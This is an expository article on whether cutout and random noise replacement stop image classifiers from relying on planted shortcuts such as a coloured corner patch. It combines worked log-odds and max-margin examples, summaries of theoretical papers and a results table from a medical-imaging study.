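# Cutout and Random Noise Replacement as Defences Against Shortcut Learning

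## Corner shortcuts and the two augmentations

Cutout and random noise replacement alter the images that a neural network trains on. Cutout sets a rectangle of an image to a constant value, while noise replacement fills the rectangle with random pixel values. Both are forms of data augmentation, in which engineers make additional training examples by changing existing ones and keeping their labels. Two research groups introduced them in 2017 to make image classifiers more accurate in general. They may also help against shortcut learning, in which a classifier relies on something that accompanies the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that seems to recognise cows well but fails when the cow is not on grassland, because the network had learned to use the grass.

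### A coloured patch in the corner

Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs in colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Every image has a 4 by 4 patch in its top left corner, which covers about 1.6% of the picture. In 9,500 of the 10,000 training images (95%), the patch is red for a cat and blue for a dog. In the other 500, the colours are swapped.

The patch is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. The animal is the core evidence, the part of the input that the task is about. Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a decision rule, while *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls an irrelevant link in the data a spurious correlation and reserves "shortcut" for the case where a model uses it. Here the shortcut is the patch itself, whether or not a network uses it.

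Researchers have not settled on a single formal definition either, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) offers one candidate, which splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but during deployment it no longer does. This definition is precise but a little too narrow for the corner patch. If the animal in the picture always determines the label, the patch can't add any information, so it would not count as spurious even for a network that relied on it alone. The looser definition avoids this problem.

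The closest published match to the example is Patched-MNIST, one of the datasets used in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026). It contains handwritten digits, and the task is to separate 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A 3 by 3 patch sits in the corner of 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high ones, so the clue is the presence of the patch, not its colour.

### Why a network uses the patch

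The patch predicts the label well and is easy for a network to detect. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these two properties predictivity and availability. To separate their effects, they built artificial datasets with two hidden features. The core feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and the shortcut did so less often, but they made the shortcut's signal in the input stronger. With enough amplification, networks relied on the shortcut even though the core feature was more predictive. Similarly, in pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, a ResNet-18 (a standard 18-layer convolutional network) relied on the shape that covered more pixels even when that shape's colour was less predictive.

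A corner patch is small, but it always sits in the same place and comes in only two colours, so a weighted sum of a few pixel values is enough to detect it. Cats, by contrast, appear in many poses and against many backgrounds. Hermann and colleagues review earlier experiments which found that networks favour features with a simple linear relation to the label over features that need a more complicated calculation.

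Lim and colleagues studied the speed of learning using the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical description of how very wide networks train. It splits a network's output into components. The remaining error in component *i* shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλᵢt), where t is training time, η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the component's eigenvalue. Training therefore fits the components with large eigenvalues first. In a small convolutional network trained on Patched-MNIST, those components were sensitive mainly to the patch. In a test on a fully connected network, the patch's availability rose as its size increased from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

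The two groups disagree about linear networks, which have no nonlinear step between layers. Hermann and colleagues proved that such networks have no bias towards the more available feature, assuming that examples within a class vary little. Lim and colleagues dropped that assumption and found that linear networks, too, give more weight to whatever feature most training images share. The disagreement matters little for the corner patch, because practical image classifiers are nonlinear and both groups observed the bias in nonlinear networks.

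A network that reads only the patch misclassifies the 500 training images whose patch has the wrong colour, so it can still reduce its training loss by learning something else. It can fit these images by learning what cats and dogs look like or by memorising them. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives such memorisation as a reason why very large networks are especially prone to shortcuts. Lim and colleagues likewise explain how a network can reach almost zero loss on training images that lack the shortcut and still misclassify new images of that kind. Perfect training accuracy therefore does not show that the network has learned to recognise cats and dogs.

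### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the problem

Engineers usually test a classifier on held-out images, split at random from the same collection as the training images, so the patch agrees with the label in about 95% of them too. Suppose one network uses only the patch, and another uses only the animal and is right 95% of the time. Both score 95% on the held-out images. If we colour each patch at random, the patch network drops to 50% and the animal network stays at 95%. If we give every patch the wrong colour, the patch network drops to zero. A shortcut-shifted test set is one in which the shortcut is absent, random or paired with the wrong label. The two networks differ in accuracy only on a test set of this kind.

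Geirhos and colleagues showed this on a toy problem by training a small fully connected network to separate stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to chance when the objects' positions changed. At least three rules would have fitted the training data: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues add that the design of a convolutional network would have ruled out the location rule. A convolutional network could still use the corner patch, because it can detect a uniform red square anywhere in the image.

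Most real networks mix the two kinds of evidence. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify birds in pictures where the bird itself indicated the label 99% of the time, and they varied how reliably the background did. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell on images where they disagreed. A statistically optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. The optimal classifier is a useful comparison because some use of a shortcut can be rational given the training data. For example, when a blurred animal could be either a cat or a dog, the colour of the patch does help.

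### One formula for both augmentations

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *KeepAugment*, write cutout and noise replacement as a single operation:

x' = (1 − M)x + Mδ

Here x is the original image and x' is the altered one. The mask M is a grid of the same height and width as the image, with a 1 at each pixel inside the chosen region and a 0 everywhere else. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the original pixel stays where M is 0 and δ replaces it where M is 1. δ is a constant in cutout and a random number drawn separately for each pixel in noise replacement. To cover the corner patch exactly, M has ones only in the first four rows of the first four columns.

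The constant is usually zero, which is black on raw pixel values. Many training programs first subtract the dataset's average, and zero is then the average colour. Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, describe cutout as filling the region with the dataset mean. Their own method, Patch Gaussian, resembles noise replacement but adds noise to the region's existing pixels, so a red patch would still look red under weak noise. Noise replacement, as defined in the formula above, removes the original patch completely.

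### Built for occlusion and overfitting

DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, introduced cutout as a regulariser, a technique that keeps a network from fitting quirks particular to its training data. They were motivated by occlusion, where one object partly hides another. Cutout sets a square of pixels to zero, centred on a random pixel that changes each time the image is used. The square measured 16 by 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 images in ten classes, and 8 by 8 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

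An early version of Cutout was more targeted. It masked the regions that most strongly activated the network, which were often heads, legs or wheels. Masking random squares worked just as well and was simpler, so the final method does that instead. Even the early version masked whatever the network responded to, rather than regions already known to be misleading.

DeVries and Taylor claimed that cutout makes a network use more of the image's context instead of relying on a few key visual features. Lewy and Mańdziuk (2021), in *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies*, repeat this as the method's main motivation. DeVries and Taylor mainly measured test error, which fell from 4.72% to 3.99% on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 that already used standard augmentation. They also compared the strength of the network's activations with and without cutout. With cutout, activations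 were generally stronger in the early layers, and in the deeper layers more activations were in the tail of the distribution. They took this to show that the network was using a wider variety of features.

The measurement does not fully support that inference. The size of an activation measures how strongly a unit in the network responds to an image, but the final answer may or may not depend on that unit. CIFAR-10 also has no planted shortcut, so the experiment could not show a network giving up a misleading feature for a better one. Better accuracy is not enough to support the inference either. Lopes and colleagues found that 16-pixel cutout raised another network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 97.0% but left its average error on corrupted images, relative to the baseline, practically unchanged.

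Zhong, Zheng and colleagues proposed the version with random values in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017). They altered each image with a probability of one half, filling a rectangle of random shape that covered 2% to 40% of the picture. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the test error was 5.17% without erasing. It fell to 4.31% with random values, 4.35% with an average colour, 4.62% with black and 4.85% with white. The gap between random values and the average colour is smaller than the variation between training runs. The shape of the altered region mattered more than the fill. When they scattered random values over about as many separate pixels, the error rose to 6.52%.

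Zhong and colleagues tested their claim of greater robustness to occlusion by covering half of each test image with random values. The error was 56.36% with Random Erasing and 75.04% without it. This is better evidence about the use of partial information than test error on clean images. But the test used the same kind of noise as the training, and it measured only how well the network classifies images when evidence is missing, so it doesn't show which evidence the network uses when everything is visible.

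Both methods place their squares at random, so they seldom cover all of a mark in a known corner. A 16 by 16 square that may cross the border, as in DeVries and Taylor's cutout, hides the whole 4 by 4 patch for 81 of the 1,024 possible centres, or about one time in 13, if it extends eight pixels before its centre and seven after. A square of the same size that must stay inside the image, as Random Erasing requires, has 289 possible positions, and only one covers the whole patch. Since the program leaves half the images alone, such a square would hide the patch about once in 578 times. DeVries and Taylor report that keeping the square inside the border and applying cutout with a probability of one half performed similarly to their main version. Two procedures can therefore be about equally good for ordinary accuracy while one hides the corner about 45 times as often.

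To stop cutout from destroying informative parts of an image, Gong and colleagues later developed a method that estimates which regions matter most to the network and avoids cutting them. It raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 95.6% to 96.1%. But if a network already used the coloured patch, the method would tend to protect the patch and could therefore favour the shortcut.

### Four edits

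We can compare four edits to the training images on the corner patch. Each is defined by a choice of M and δ in the formula, and none changes the label.

| Edit | Region M | Fill δ | What the network finds in the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-position cutout | A square in a new random place each time | A constant | Usually the original patch |
| Targeted zeroing | Always the corner patch | Zero | The same blank square in every image |
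| Targeted noise | Always the corner patch | Fresh random values each time | A speckled square unrelated to the label |
| Swapping | Always the corner patch | Red or blue, with equal chance | A normal-looking patch whose colour says nothing about the label |

Targeted zeroing and targeted noise are both forms of targeted masking, which applies cutout or noise replacement at the shortcut's known location. Swapping replaces the shortcut with a randomly chosen version of it, so that red and blue patches appear equally often with cats and with dogs. For swapping, the engineer needs to know what the versions of the shortcut look like as well as where it is, while masking needs only the location. All three edits remove the link between the corner and the label. They differ in whether the network still trains on coloured patches, which matters once such patches appear in use.

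### What "attending to" the patch can mean

People often say that a model "attends to" the wrong part of an image, and the phrase covers three different things.

Reliance is how much a model's output changes when a given piece of evidence changes. To test whether the network relies on the patch, we can change the patch in a picture of a cat from red to blue, leave everything else the same and run the network again. If its answer changes from "cat" to "dog", it relies on the patch for that picture. Hermann and colleagues ran a similar test, feeding each trained network 900 combinations of the core and shortcut features and recording which feature its decisions followed. Reliance describes behaviour, so the definition applies to any kind of model.

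An attribution map scores each pixel in an image by its estimated importance to a prediction. Gong and colleagues used one of the simplest kinds, the absolute value of the gradient of the network's score for the label. This gradient is the rate at which the score changes as each pixel value changes. Lim and colleagues used a related gradient map when they found that the fastest-learned components picked out the corner patch. Such a map estimates the network's reliance on each pixel and can be wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change to a pixel. Turning a red patch blue is a large change to 16 pixels at once, and the network may respond to it quite differently.

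Some networks, such as vision transformers, have attention weights, but the ResNets in the experiments above do not. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and, in each layer, updates its description of every square with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The attention weights are the proportions in that mixture. If the squares measure 4 by 4 pixels, a 32 by 32 image has 64 of them, and the coloured patch fills exactly one. A large weight on that square means that one layer uses a lot of information from it, but later layers may discard that information. Information about the colour can also reach the output through other squares that absorbed it in earlier layers.

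To evaluate a defence, we need to know how it affects the network's reliance on the shortcut. Attribution maps and attention weights are evidence of this, but they can mislead in either direction. A map may show little in the corner even though the network's answer flips when the patch changes colour, or it may highlight the corner even though the answer stays the same.

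## What theory predicts

Random-position cutout can weaken the link between the patch and the label only in images where it hides the patch. DeVries and Taylor's 16 by 16 square hides the whole patch in only about 8% of cases and misses it entirely in about 86%. In the other 6%, it covers part of the patch but leaves some of the colour visible.

A patch in the middle of the image would disappear about twice as often as one in the corner, because squares can reach the middle from every side but the corner only from inside the image. The square's centre can lie in any of 13 rows and 13 columns, instead of 9 of each for the corner, which gives a probability of (13/32)², or 16.5%.

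Over 100 passes through the training data, each image would appear about 8 times without the corner patch and 92 times with all or part of it. An engineer who knows where the patch is can hide it far more often. Even then, the result depends on what replaces the patch and on how reliable the animal is as a clue.

### Hiding the patch in half the images

The worked example below, which is not a published result, shows how zeroing the patch in a random half of the training images can fail completely.

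The model has two clues. The animal's appearance agrees with the label 90% of the time, because some pictures are blurred or badly cropped, and the patch agrees with it 95% of the time. Assume that, for a given label, the two clues go wrong independently of each other. A convenient measure of a clue's strength is its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the rate of agreement:

- animal: ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20
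- patch: ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94

The log-odds of independent clues can be added together. Logistic regression, a linear model that outputs log-odds, learns exactly these two numbers as its weights if it has unlimited data. When a cat-like animal has a blue patch, the total favours "dog" because the patch's weight of 2.94 is larger than the animal's 2.20. This is the best guess for images like those in the training set, where the patch indicates the correct class in 68% of such conflicts.

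Zeroing the patch in half the images changes neither number. The remaining red patches still appear with 19 cats for every dog, so their log-odds remain 2.94. A blank corner is equally common with cats and dogs, so its log-odds are zero. The model therefore uses the patch whenever it is visible and the animal when the corner is blank.

Swapping the patch in half the images, by contrast, lowers its overall agreement with the label to 72.5%, because the patch agrees 95% of the time in the images the engineer leaves alone and 50% of the time in the rest. This is a log-odds of 0.97, so the animal now outweighs the patch. Swapping the patch in slightly more than one image in nine would be enough, because agreement then falls below the animal's 90%.

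Noise replacement gives the same result as zeroing if the model can distinguish noise from a patch. The patch has 48 values (16 pixels in three colours), and random values almost never form a uniform red or blue square. A model that distinguishes the two can treat a speckled corner as a third state, besides red and blue, that carries no information about the label.

| Edit to half the images | Animal's weight | Patch's weight | Accuracy, patch as in training | Patch absent | Patch colour random | Patch colour wrong |
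|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Zeroing | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Noise, if recognisable | 2.20 | 2.94 | 95% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Swapping | 2.20 | 0.97 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Swapping lowers accuracy on ordinary test images by five points, because the model no longer uses a clue that was informative there. The table also shows that testing on images without the patch can fail to detect reliance on it. All four models score 90% on those images, although three of them follow the patch whenever it is present, and the difference appears only when the patch has a random or wrong colour.

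The result does not require a linear model. Hiding the patch at random does not change the probability of each label given the animal and a visible patch. Any model with enough flexibility and training data to learn this probability will therefore treat images with visible patches as it would if no patches had been hidden during training.

### Where a few masked images are enough

The animal in that example was sometimes misleading. Suppose instead that both the animal and the patch agree with the label in every training image. Many weightings of the two clues then fit the data perfectly, and the training procedure determines which one the model learns. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, uses the known result that gradient descent on the logistic loss moves towards the max-margin solution in this case. Among all sets of weights of the same overall length, this solution makes the lowest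 score for a correct label as high as possible.

Let a and b be the strengths of the animal and patch signals in the input, and let w₁ and w₂ be their weights. The correct label's score on every unedited image is aw₁ + bw₂. The max-margin weights are proportional to a and b, so the two signals contribute to the score in the ratio a² to b². If the patch signal is twice as strong as the animal signal, it contributes four times as much, so a patch of the wrong colour reverses the answer.

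If the patch is blanked in a single training image, that image's score is only aw₁, which is lower than the others as long as w₂ is positive. Because the length of the weight vector is limited, any weight on the patch also leaves less for w₁. The best solution therefore puts all the weight on the animal, so masking one image is enough to remove the patch's influence.

This result describes the end of a very long training run because, as Alavi points out, the weights approach the max-margin direction only at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. We can calculate the path of the weights exactly if half the images are blank, the patch signal is twice as strong and the loss is exponential, which has the same limit as the logistic loss. Starting from zero weights, the animal's contribution v and the patch's contribution u satisfy e^u + u − 1 = 4v. The patch contributes more until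 both reach about 1.9. By the time the animal's contribution is 5, the patch's is 2.9. The patch's weight never shrinks, but the animal's weight outgrows it. If training stops before the crossover, the model still classifies by the patch when its colour is wrong.

However, random-position cutout can also hide the animal and leave the patch visible. Such an image has a score of bw₂, so the model needs some weight on the patch to classify it. If the training set contains both kinds of masked image, the max-margin solution makes the contributions of the animal and the patch equal, and a patch of the wrong colour produces a tie. This is an extreme case, since a 16 by 16 square covers at most a quarter of the image and will seldom hide a whole animal. Still, it shows that if cutout makes networks use a wider range of features, as DeVries and Taylor suggest, a shortcut can be one of them.

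The max-margin model's prediction also seems too optimistic for the original example, in which 500 of the 10,000 patches have the wrong colour. In the model, if the animal is always a reliable clue, those 500 exceptions are enough to remove the patch's influence without any augmentation. But a large network can memorise the exceptions, which a linear model with two clues cannot do.

### Masking the patch in every image

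An engineer who knows where the patch is can also mask it in every training image. The corner then contains no information about the label, whatever the fill. The choice of fill still matters, particularly for fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one dataset is trained further on another.

In a linear model, the gradient for a pixel's weight is the prediction error multiplied by the pixel's value. If that value is always zero, the gradient is also zero and the weight doesn't change. A model trained from scratch therefore keeps its small random weights in the corner, while a model that has already learned to rely on the patch keeps that reliance, which affects its predictions again when coloured patches reappear.

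Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, erodes the old weights slowly. With a typical learning rate of 0.01 and weight decay of 0.0005, 99.5% of a weight remains after 1,000 steps. Using a constant other than zero is not much better than using zero, because it produces a gradient only for the model's combined response to that constant. Grey or black pixels, for example, do little to change the difference between the model's responses to red and blue.

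Noise puts direct pressure on the corner weights. Take a linear model with squared loss, and let y be the correct output, s the score from the rest of the image and θ the corner's weights. Let δ be the random pixel values, with mean zero and variance σ². The average loss on one image is then

E[(y − s − θ·δ)²] = (y − s)² + σ²‖θ‖²

where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared corner weights. The second term is a penalty, and it is smallest when every corner weight is zero. Intuitively, a model that still uses the corner adds a random amount to every score, which makes its predictions worse. Each step of training multiplies the corner weights by 1 − 2ησ² on average, where η is the learning rate. Random values spread evenly over a range of width one have a variance of 1/12. With a learning rate of 0.01, about 19% of the original weight is left after 1,000 steps and practically nothing after 10,000.

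With the logistic loss, the penalty depends on how confident the model is. For weak noise, it is about ½p(1 − p)σ²‖θ‖², where p is the model's probability for the correct label. The penalty is about 25 times weaker at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.5. A confident model that fits its masked training images well may therefore be slow to lose its reliance on the corner.

*The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (Lin, Kaushik and colleagues, 2022) derives a general version of the squared-loss result for augmentations whose edited copies average out to the original image. Training a linear model on the copies is then equivalent to training it on the n original images with an added penalty of nθᵀCθ, where θ now stands for all the weights. The matrix C is the average covariance of the copies, which describes how much the augmentation makes each feature vary and which features vary together.

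Lin and colleagues' formulas allow a direct comparison of filling with zeros and filling with noise. Suppose the augmentation hides each feature independently with probability β and rescales the rest to keep the average unchanged. With zeros, the penalty on a feature's squared weight is β/(1 − β) times the feature's average squared value. Noise replacement, which they call pepper noise, adds βσ²/(1 − β)² to this penalty for every feature, where σ² is the variance of the noise. The extra term is ordinary ridge regularisation, a uniform penalty on large weights. It equals 2σ² when β is 1/2.

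These formulas do not cover a region that is always masked, which needs the separate calculation above, because β is then 1 and the denominators are zero. Lin and colleagues also test their models on data from the original distribution, so no shortcut stops working at test time. Their error bounds describe how augmentation affects ordinary generalisation, and they found that masking can improve or worsen it depending on the data.

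The choice of squared loss also matters. In the earlier example with two clues, a linear model trained with squared loss and no augmentation gives the animal a weight of 0.32 and the patch 0.67. Zeroing the patch in half the images changes these weights to 0.64 and 0.44, so the animal now has the larger weight, whereas logistic regression's weights do not change. Under squared loss, the images with blank corners are fitted better by a larger weight on the animal, and the linear model has to use the same weight for every image. A flexible network can treat blank and coloured corners differently, so the logistic result is the better guide to what it would eventually learn.

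The arguments about zeros and noise assume that each corner pixel has its own weights, as in a linear model or the first layer of a fully connected network. A convolutional network instead applies the same small filters at every position. When the corner is blank, its pixels contribute nothing to the gradient of the first filters, but the rest of the image continues to change them. A filter that detects red may survive because it also helps to recognise red objects elsewhere.

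The last stage of a ResNet averages each feature over all positions, so evidence of a red square reaches the output through the same weights wherever the square is. If few masked images contain anything similar, training has little effect on those weights, and the old reliance can survive. Noise may not remove it either, because training with noise penalises the network's response to speckled squares, which can be quite different from its response to a uniform red one. The linear theory gives a reason to prefer noise to zeros for fine-tuning, but it does not guarantee that a convolutional network will stop relying on the patch.

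### An additive rule for several shortcuts

Images often contain more than one shortcut, and an engineer may know about only some of them. Alavi's linear model applies to this case. Each image has one core clue and any number of shortcuts, every clue either agrees or disagrees with the label, and the clues are independent once the label is known. Cats and dogs are equally common. The engineer's edit replaces a known shortcut with a random version in every training image, which amounts to swapping. Alavi calls these shortcuts "covered".

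Each clue has a salience, s. When clues are sometimes wrong and data are unlimited, the salience is the log-odds from the earlier example. In the max-margin case, where the core and the uncovered shortcuts are always right during training, it is the squared strength of the signal. The same rule then holds in both cases. For an image whose core clue is correct, calculate

M = s(core) + the saliences of uncovered shortcuts that agree with the label − the saliences of uncovered shortcuts that disagree with it

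The model classifies the image correctly if M is positive and incorrectly otherwise. Covered shortcuts add nothing to the sum because their weights are zero.

The worst case is an image in which every uncovered shortcut disagrees with the label. Covering another shortcut removes a negative term from the sum of saliences, so worst-group accuracy cannot fall as coverage grows. The engineer does not have to cover every shortcut, because the model gets every group right once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the shortcuts that remain.

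Covering shortcuts one at a time can temporarily make the model worse on some groups. In one of Alavi's examples, the core is right 80% of the time and three shortcuts are right 95%, 88% and 60% of the time. The core's salience is 1.39, and those of the shortcuts are 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. With no edits, M is about −4.0 in the worst group. It rises to −1.0 if the engineer covers the first shortcut and to +1.0 if the engineer covers the first two, so the third needs no edit. But in images where only the second shortcut is misleading, M starts at about 2.7 because the first shortcut helps to outweigh the second. Covering the first shortcut lowers M to −0.2, and the model begins to misclassify these images.

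The theory also allows for edits that accidentally change the core while keeping the old label, as when an image editor turns a cat into something more like a dog. In the logistic case, the model tolerates a share of such errors up to

δ* = (p − q)/(2p − 1)

Here p is the core's rate of agreement, and q is the probability that corresponds to the combined log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts. With a core that agrees 90% of the time and no uncovered shortcuts, q and the tolerance are both 50%. If one shortcut that is right 70% of the time remains, the tolerance falls to 25%. The max-margin case is far more fragile, because a single bad edit can make the solution give the core no weight if the uncovered shortcuts are perfectly predictive and the sample also contains a good edit with the opposite pattern of covered shortcuts. This is more of a risk for elaborate edits than for cutout, since covering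 a small corner patch will rarely change an image's class from cat to dog.

Alavi checked the rule by fitting logistic regression to simulated data with three or five shortcuts. With 100,000 examples, the rule and the fitted model disagreed on 0.39% of 7,680 group evaluations, and every disagreement was a near-tie. When the simulation covered one more shortcut, accuracy changed in the direction the theory predicted in 99.4% of 19,200 cases. The simulated data followed the model's assumptions, so these results confirm the mathematics and show that it holds for finite samples, but they are not evidence that real images behave the same way. Alavi discloses that generative AI tools helped draft the proofs, which the author and a separate model-based review then checked. Deep networks trained on images mostly changed in the predicted directions but did not reproduce every part of the theory.

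When Alavi edited half the training examples in a simulation instead of all of them, the covered shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted declines in group accuracy occurred. In the earlier example, making the swap in only half the images also leaves the patch with some weight, a log-odds of 0.97 instead of zero.

The rule for swapping does not carry over directly to zeroing. Zeroing the shortcut in every image leaves its weights undetermined, because they do not affect the training loss. Zeroing it in only some images leaves the log-odds of a visible shortcut unchanged. The rule also treats the core as a single ready-made clue, whereas a network has to learn to recognise cats and dogs from pixels.

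### Rare features and memorised exceptions

Two theories of feature learning address that last gap. *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022) treats training as a race between learning features and memorising individual images. Its mathematical model represents an image as a set of patches, which here means small pieces of the image, not the coloured square. One patch contains a core feature, such as a cow facing left or right, and some of these features are much rarer than others. Another patch contains strong random noise that is different in every image. The noise lets a network memorise the training images but doesn't help it with new ones.

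A two-layer convolutional network learns a feature in time proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of images that contain the feature. It memorises an image through its noise in time proportional to n/σ^q, where n is the number of images, σ is the strength of the noise and q is a constant of at least 3 that depends on the network's activation function. The network therefore learns a feature before memorising the images that contain it only if ρ is much larger than σ^q/n. Once it has memorised them, its errors on them are small, which leaves hardly any gradient for learning the feature.

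Shen and colleagues proved that, without augmentation, the network can fit every training image and still do little better than guess on new images with the rare features. If such images make up half the data, the error rate is at least about 25%. They then considered an augmentation that makes every core feature equally common, much as flipping images makes left-facing and right-facing cows equally common. With this augmentation, the network learns all the features before it starts to memorise, and its test error is close to zero.

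The proofs assume gradient descent on the whole training set, far more dimensions than images and a particular stopping time. Shen and colleagues do not rule out that the network would learn the rare features later without augmentation. A more important limitation for the corner patch is that the augmentation in the theorem changes how often core features appear and does not mask anything. Shen and colleagues name cutout as a method their approach might help explain, but they do not analyse it.

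The theory covers shortcuts only in an informal extension, in which the speed at which a network learns a misleading feature depends on how much more often the feature occurs with one label than with the other. For example, a red patch might appear in 95% of cat images and 5% of dog images, a difference of 90 percentage points. Zeroing the patch in half the images changes these figures to 47.5% and 2.5%, while swapping it in half changes them to 72.5% and 27.5%. Both edits reduce the difference to 45 points, so they should slow early learning of the patch equally. Their effects differ only later, as the patch's log-odds approach 2.94 with zeroing and 0.97 with swapping.

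This suggests that the length of training could affect how well zeroing seems to work. In the earlier example, the animal is right 90% of the time and wrong 10%, a difference of 80 points. If the patch and the animal are equally strong signals in the input, logistic regression without augmentation initially learns the patch faster than the animal. With either edit, it initially learns the patch more slowly than the animal. With zeroing, however, the patch overtakes the animal later in training, so an engineer who stopped early could conclude that zeroing had worked. Shen and colleagues did not prove any such result, but they ran a small cat-and-dog experiment with a planted shortcut.

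Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, analyse cutout itself in a similar model. Each image has one piece with a core feature, one with strong noise and several with weaker background noise. The core features are common, rare or extremely rare. Under the paper's assumptions, common features are learned fastest, followed by strong noise, rare features, background noise and finally extremely rare features.

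With plain training, a two-layer convolutional network learns the common features and memorises the other images through their strong noise. Cutout sometimes removes the piece with the strong noise and leaves the rare feature in place. The network then cannot use the strong noise to classify the image, and it learns the rare feature because it learns rare features faster than background noise. In one setting that satisfies the assumptions, an image has eight pieces and cutout removes two at random, which removes the strong noise but keeps the feature about 21% of the time. The network still does not learn extremely rare features, because it memorises background noise even faster and cutout cannot remove all the pieces that contain it.

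The theorems predict that a network with plain training classifies images with common features correctly and the rest at chance, so its error is half the combined share of rare and extremely rare features. With cutout, the error is half the share of extremely rare features alone. If common, rare and extremely rare features make up 80%, 15% and 5% of the data, the predicted accuracy is 90% for plain training and 97.5% for cutout. Oh and Yun used these shares in a simulation with 300 examples, and the networks learned the predicted kinds of features, even though the settings did not meet all of the theory's assumptions.

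Oh and Yun also proved that a network trained with CutMix learns all three kinds of features. CutMix pastes a region of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the areas. The network learns to use every piece of a training image about equally, including the noise, which they warn could hurt performance on real data.

None of the noise in the model is related to the label, so the theorems don't cover shortcuts. The coloured patch appears in thousands of images and predicts the label in most of them, so it behaves more like one of the model's common features, which a network learns first with or without cutout. The proof that cutout helps with rare core features therefore doesn't rule out that the network will still rely on the patch.

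The same mechanism might help by making the 500 images with the wrong patch colour harder to memorise. These are the images that the network is most likely to memorise, and if cutout often hides the details it would use to do so, training puts more pressure on the network to learn what the animals look like. In the max-margin model, exceptions that the network has to classify by the animal remove the patch's influence. Cutout could therefore reduce reliance on the patch even though a random square hides the corner only 8% of the time. No theorem in these papers establishes this effect, and it would depend on the number of exceptions. If every cat had a red patch and every dog a blue one, there would be no exceptions and so no benefit of this kind.

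## Experiments that score accuracy

Random-position cutout seldom hides a mark in the corner, so in theory it is unlikely to stop a network from using one. Researchers have tested such defences by planting a shortcut in the training images, training networks with and without masking, and comparing their scores on shortcut-shifted test sets. Some experiments mask random regions, while others mask the regions that a trained network's attribution map scores highest, which might find the shortcut even when the engineer doesn't know where it is.

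### Random cutout on medical images

*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compares several defences against shortcuts that the researchers planted in two collections of medical images. In one task, a ResNet-18 had to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in CheXpert chest X-rays. In the other, it had to tell malignant from benign growths in ISIC 2017 skin images. The training sets were small, with 2,914 X-rays and 1,120 skin images.

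Each main experiment used one of three shortcuts: faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed position, or a small square whose position varied between images. The shortcut was linked to the diagnosis during training, and Boland and colleagues set the strength of this link, which they call prevalence, to 100%, 95%, 85% or 75%. In the test images, the shortcut was equally common in both classes. Boland and colleagues call the masking method CutOut but credit it to Zhong and colleagues, who introduced Random Erasing, so the masked regions may have contained random values instead of a constant.

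The study compared cutout with plain training, with a clean baseline (a network trained on images without any planted shortcut), and with its own proposed method, distillation from a specialist teacher. The teacher network trains on a shortcut-free version of a fifth of the data. The student network trains on the remaining images, which contain the shortcut, and the loss penalises it for departing from the teacher's class probabilities at several depths. Unlike cutout, distillation therefore needs some images known to be free of the shortcut.

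One of their measures is the gap in true positive rate, which compares how often a network detects the disease when the shortcut is present and when it is absent. A gap of 1 means the network detects every diseased image that has the shortcut and none that lacks it. The table gives the average gap over five training runs.

| Training | Prevalence | X-ray, noise | X-ray, fixed square | X-ray, moving square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square | Skin, moving square |
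|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean baseline | none | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Plain | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| CutOut | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Distillation | 100% | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Plain | 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| CutOut | 95% | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
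| Distillation | 95% | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Plain | 75% | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| CutOut | 75% | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Distillation | 75% | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
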